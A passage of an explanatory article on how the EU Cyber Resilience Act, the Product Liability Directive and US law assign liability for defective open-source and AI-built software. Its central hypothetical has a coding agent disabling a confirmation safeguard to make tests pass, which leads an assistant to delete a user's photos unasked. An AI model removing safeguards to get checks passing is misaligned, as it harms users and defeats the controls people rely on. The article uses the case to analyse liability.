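Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules. The policy doesn't have to include any particular safeguard, such as a second reviewer, so a foundation could comply even if Ines approved every change alone.

People who contribute code to a project they don't control have no duties under the Act. The European Commission explained who controls a project in non-binding guidance published on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the people responsible for open-source software are those who publish it and have primary control over its development and releases. That excludes Karl and may include Ines, but she has no duties if she gives the software away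 and doesn't make money from it in another way. A company that sells one version and gives away another is the manufacturer of the paid version and has a steward's duties for the free one.

The guidance is more lenient about donations and paid support than the Act's introduction. In the introduction, possible signs of commercial activity include donations above a project's costs, unless the recipient doesn't intend to make a profit, and paid support that does more than recover costs. Under the guidance, a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit even if donations exceed costs, and merely offering paid support doesn't make the software commercial. A court could interpret the Act more strictly.

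### Who pays under the Directive

The Directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to the Directive's introduction, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, software counts as a product even if it runs on the provider's servers. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out software that people only use remotely, so the Directive can cover an online chatbot that the Act doesn't.

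Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers make and supply it outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for the damage it causes, and several obvious defences fail:

- An attacker's or volunteer's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.
- No contract or licence can exclude liability to the injured person.
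- The manufacturer can't escape by showing that the defect arrived later, in an update under its control.

A defendant can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though some states may drop this defence. The defence would be hard to argue for a defect in one readable line of code in a public repository.

The author's identity therefore hardly matters for compensation. If Jia Tan's backdoor had reached a product covered by these rules and destroyed a consumer's photos, the consumer could have claimed compensation from the manufacturer without knowing who Jia Tan was.

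The Directive wouldn't help most people affected by attacks like the one on LiteLLM. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury or death, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A company that has to replace stolen passwords or pay for an attacker's cloud use has no claim under it.

Records matter more in court than in the due diligence checks. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer may try to rebut this. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. The Act's requirement of a secure default could well be such a rule. Claims are normally possible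 for ten years after the product reaches the market, far longer than GitHub keeps a public project's test results, so a manufacturer would be wise to keep its own copies.

### Which countries are ready

Germany's new rules take effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a report for the news site ifun.de. Austria is late, as consultation on its draft ended on 12 November and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament when Januschewsky (2026) wrote *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December.

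A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does. An Austrian consumer harmed by a product released in the meantime may therefore have to rely on the old law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. Products on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules everywhere. In May 2026, the EU corrected the new text to cover products released after 8 December, because the original wording, "after 9 December", left out those released on 9 December itself.

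These laws now apply to people like Januschewsky, who works in communications and builds his own tools with Claude Code. He planned to start testing his first app for other users in mid-December. Anyone who supplies such an app commercially is its manufacturer, no matter how much of it an AI wrote. Januschewsky considers the liability rules more important than the EU's AI Act for small firms that build software.

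### One deletion, four possible defendants

Suppose all these rules apply by 2028. A non-profit foundation hosts `askfirst`. Karl asks a coding agent to stop the tests from hanging, and the agent turns off the confirmation step. Ines, an unpaid volunteer, merges the change. A company builds the new version into a desktop assistant and sells it in Germany. Marta, a customer, asks the assistant to free up some disk space, and it deletes her family photos without asking.

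The two texts settle the basic position:

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | No duties | Not liable |
| The foundation | A steward's duties, without fines | Not liable if its work is non-commercial |
| The company | All of a manufacturer's duties | Liable if the assistant was defective |
| The agent's maker | A manufacturer's duties for the agent itself, if users install it | Liable for damage caused by a defective agent |

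Much else is untested. The Directive leaves other national claims in place, so Marta could still sue Ines for negligence. She would have to convince a court that a volunteer owed a duty of care to a stranger who bought someone else's product. A project rule like the kernel's, which gives submitters "full responsibility", might help her case, but neither of the two EU laws gives such rules any legal effect.

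**The foundation** is in a similar position. If it had no cybersecurity policy, Marta might cite that as evidence of negligence, but it isn't clear that a steward's duties are meant to protect individual users. The Directive doesn't mention stewards, so the foundation's protection under it depends only on whether its work counts as non-commercial.

Marta's best claim is against the company. It can't avoid liability by blaming Ines, and since she isn't liable under the Directive, it can't use the Directive to recover the money from her. It could argue that the assistant wasn't defective because Marta asked it to delete files. I doubt this would work, since most people would expect to see a list before their photos were deleted. How much she would receive is less certain, because the Directive covers material losses, such as the cost of recovering the files, but leaves compensation for sentimental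 value to national law. If she had lost her clients' files instead, she would have no claim under the Directive.

The company could easily have protected itself by setting `ask_before_running` to True in its own code, although that wouldn't have helped against an override like vLLM's.

The position of **the agent's maker** is the least certain. The Directive's introduction treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but the only component of the assistant here is the code the agent wrote, not the agent itself. The maker could also argue that this code is information, because the introduction says that the "mere source code of software" isn't a product. (That distinction is awkward for Python, where the installed package is largely source code.) Marta could reply that her complaint is about the agent, which is a product, and that people are entitled to expect an agent not to remove a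 safeguard to get tests to pass.

She would then have to show that the agent caused her loss, even though Karl, Ines and the company each had a chance to stop the change. Their mistakes wouldn't reduce the maker's liability if the agent was defective, but a court might decide that the real cause was the decision to merge or ship the code. The session log would be important evidence, if anyone still had it. The maker's terms of service typically limit its liability, but Karl's agreement to them couldn't bind Marta.

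### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of either law, so Marta's claim there would depend mostly on contracts and state negligence law. Open-source licences contain broad disclaimers. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the authors' liability in contract and in tort (civil wrongs, including negligence). A company that builds `askfirst` into its product accepts those terms and would struggle to recover anything from Ines or the foundation.

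Marta never accepted that licence, but she probably accepted the company's own terms, which may cap damages or send disputes to private arbitration. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the company owed her a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her loss. If the company had tested the assistant and checked its components, it might not be liable, whereas under the Directive its care would make no difference. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and it is debatable whether deleted photos count as damaged property.

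American states have strict product liability, but courts have traditionally been reluctant to apply it to software. This may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* reports that lawmakers also proposed AI safeguards in the summer and early autumn of 2026.

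In America, Marta would have the same problem proving causation against the coding agent's maker as in Europe, and she would also have to prove that the maker was careless unless a court treated the agent as a product. European businesses that lose work files are in much the same position as she would be, because the Directive doesn't cover them and they have to rely on contracts and ordinary national law.

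### Criticisms of the European approach

Free-software developers were alarmed when the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022. According to Fermigier, their main concern was the meaning of "commercial activity", which determines whether the Act applies. He thinks the final text and the guidance have clarified the term in a way that spares individual contributors and projects that don't make money. That answers most of the objection, though the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group's *CRA FAQ*, a community guide to the Act, still lists topics that need clarification from the Commission.

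Companies worried more about paperwork. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomes changes that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate compliance work. The Act treats a software update as a substantial modification, which can require a new assessment, if the update changes the product's purpose or increases the risk. A fix that only reduces risk doesn't count. An update that brought in Karl's line might count if someone noticed what the line did.

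Another objection is that the law does not hold liable the people who control the default. Ines can weaken a setting that thousands of products rely on, and the companies pay. The reply is that the companies earn the money and can test the software or buy insurance, while a volunteer who faced such claims would probably stop maintaining it. This seems right to me as a way to compensate Marta. It does less to prevent the next mistake, because a manufacturer has to share a repair after finding a fault but doesn't have to help pay for the review that might have caught it.

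The Act allows voluntary security attestation programmes, in which someone assesses an open-source project against the Act's requirements. Companies that use the project could pay for the assessment, and all of them could rely on the result. This would be more useful to `askfirst` than a questionnaire from each company, but Fermigier noted in September that no such programme existed yet.

Coding agents also raise a dispute over whether the EU needs separate liability rules for AI. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back. Opponents often argue that the rules would discourage innovation. One Green member answered, "If a phone charger explodes in your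 house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits the desktop assistant, which harmed its own user directly, better than the coding agent, whose change passed through three other parties before it reached Marta. A new liability rule would have to specify how those parties and the agent's maker should share the loss.
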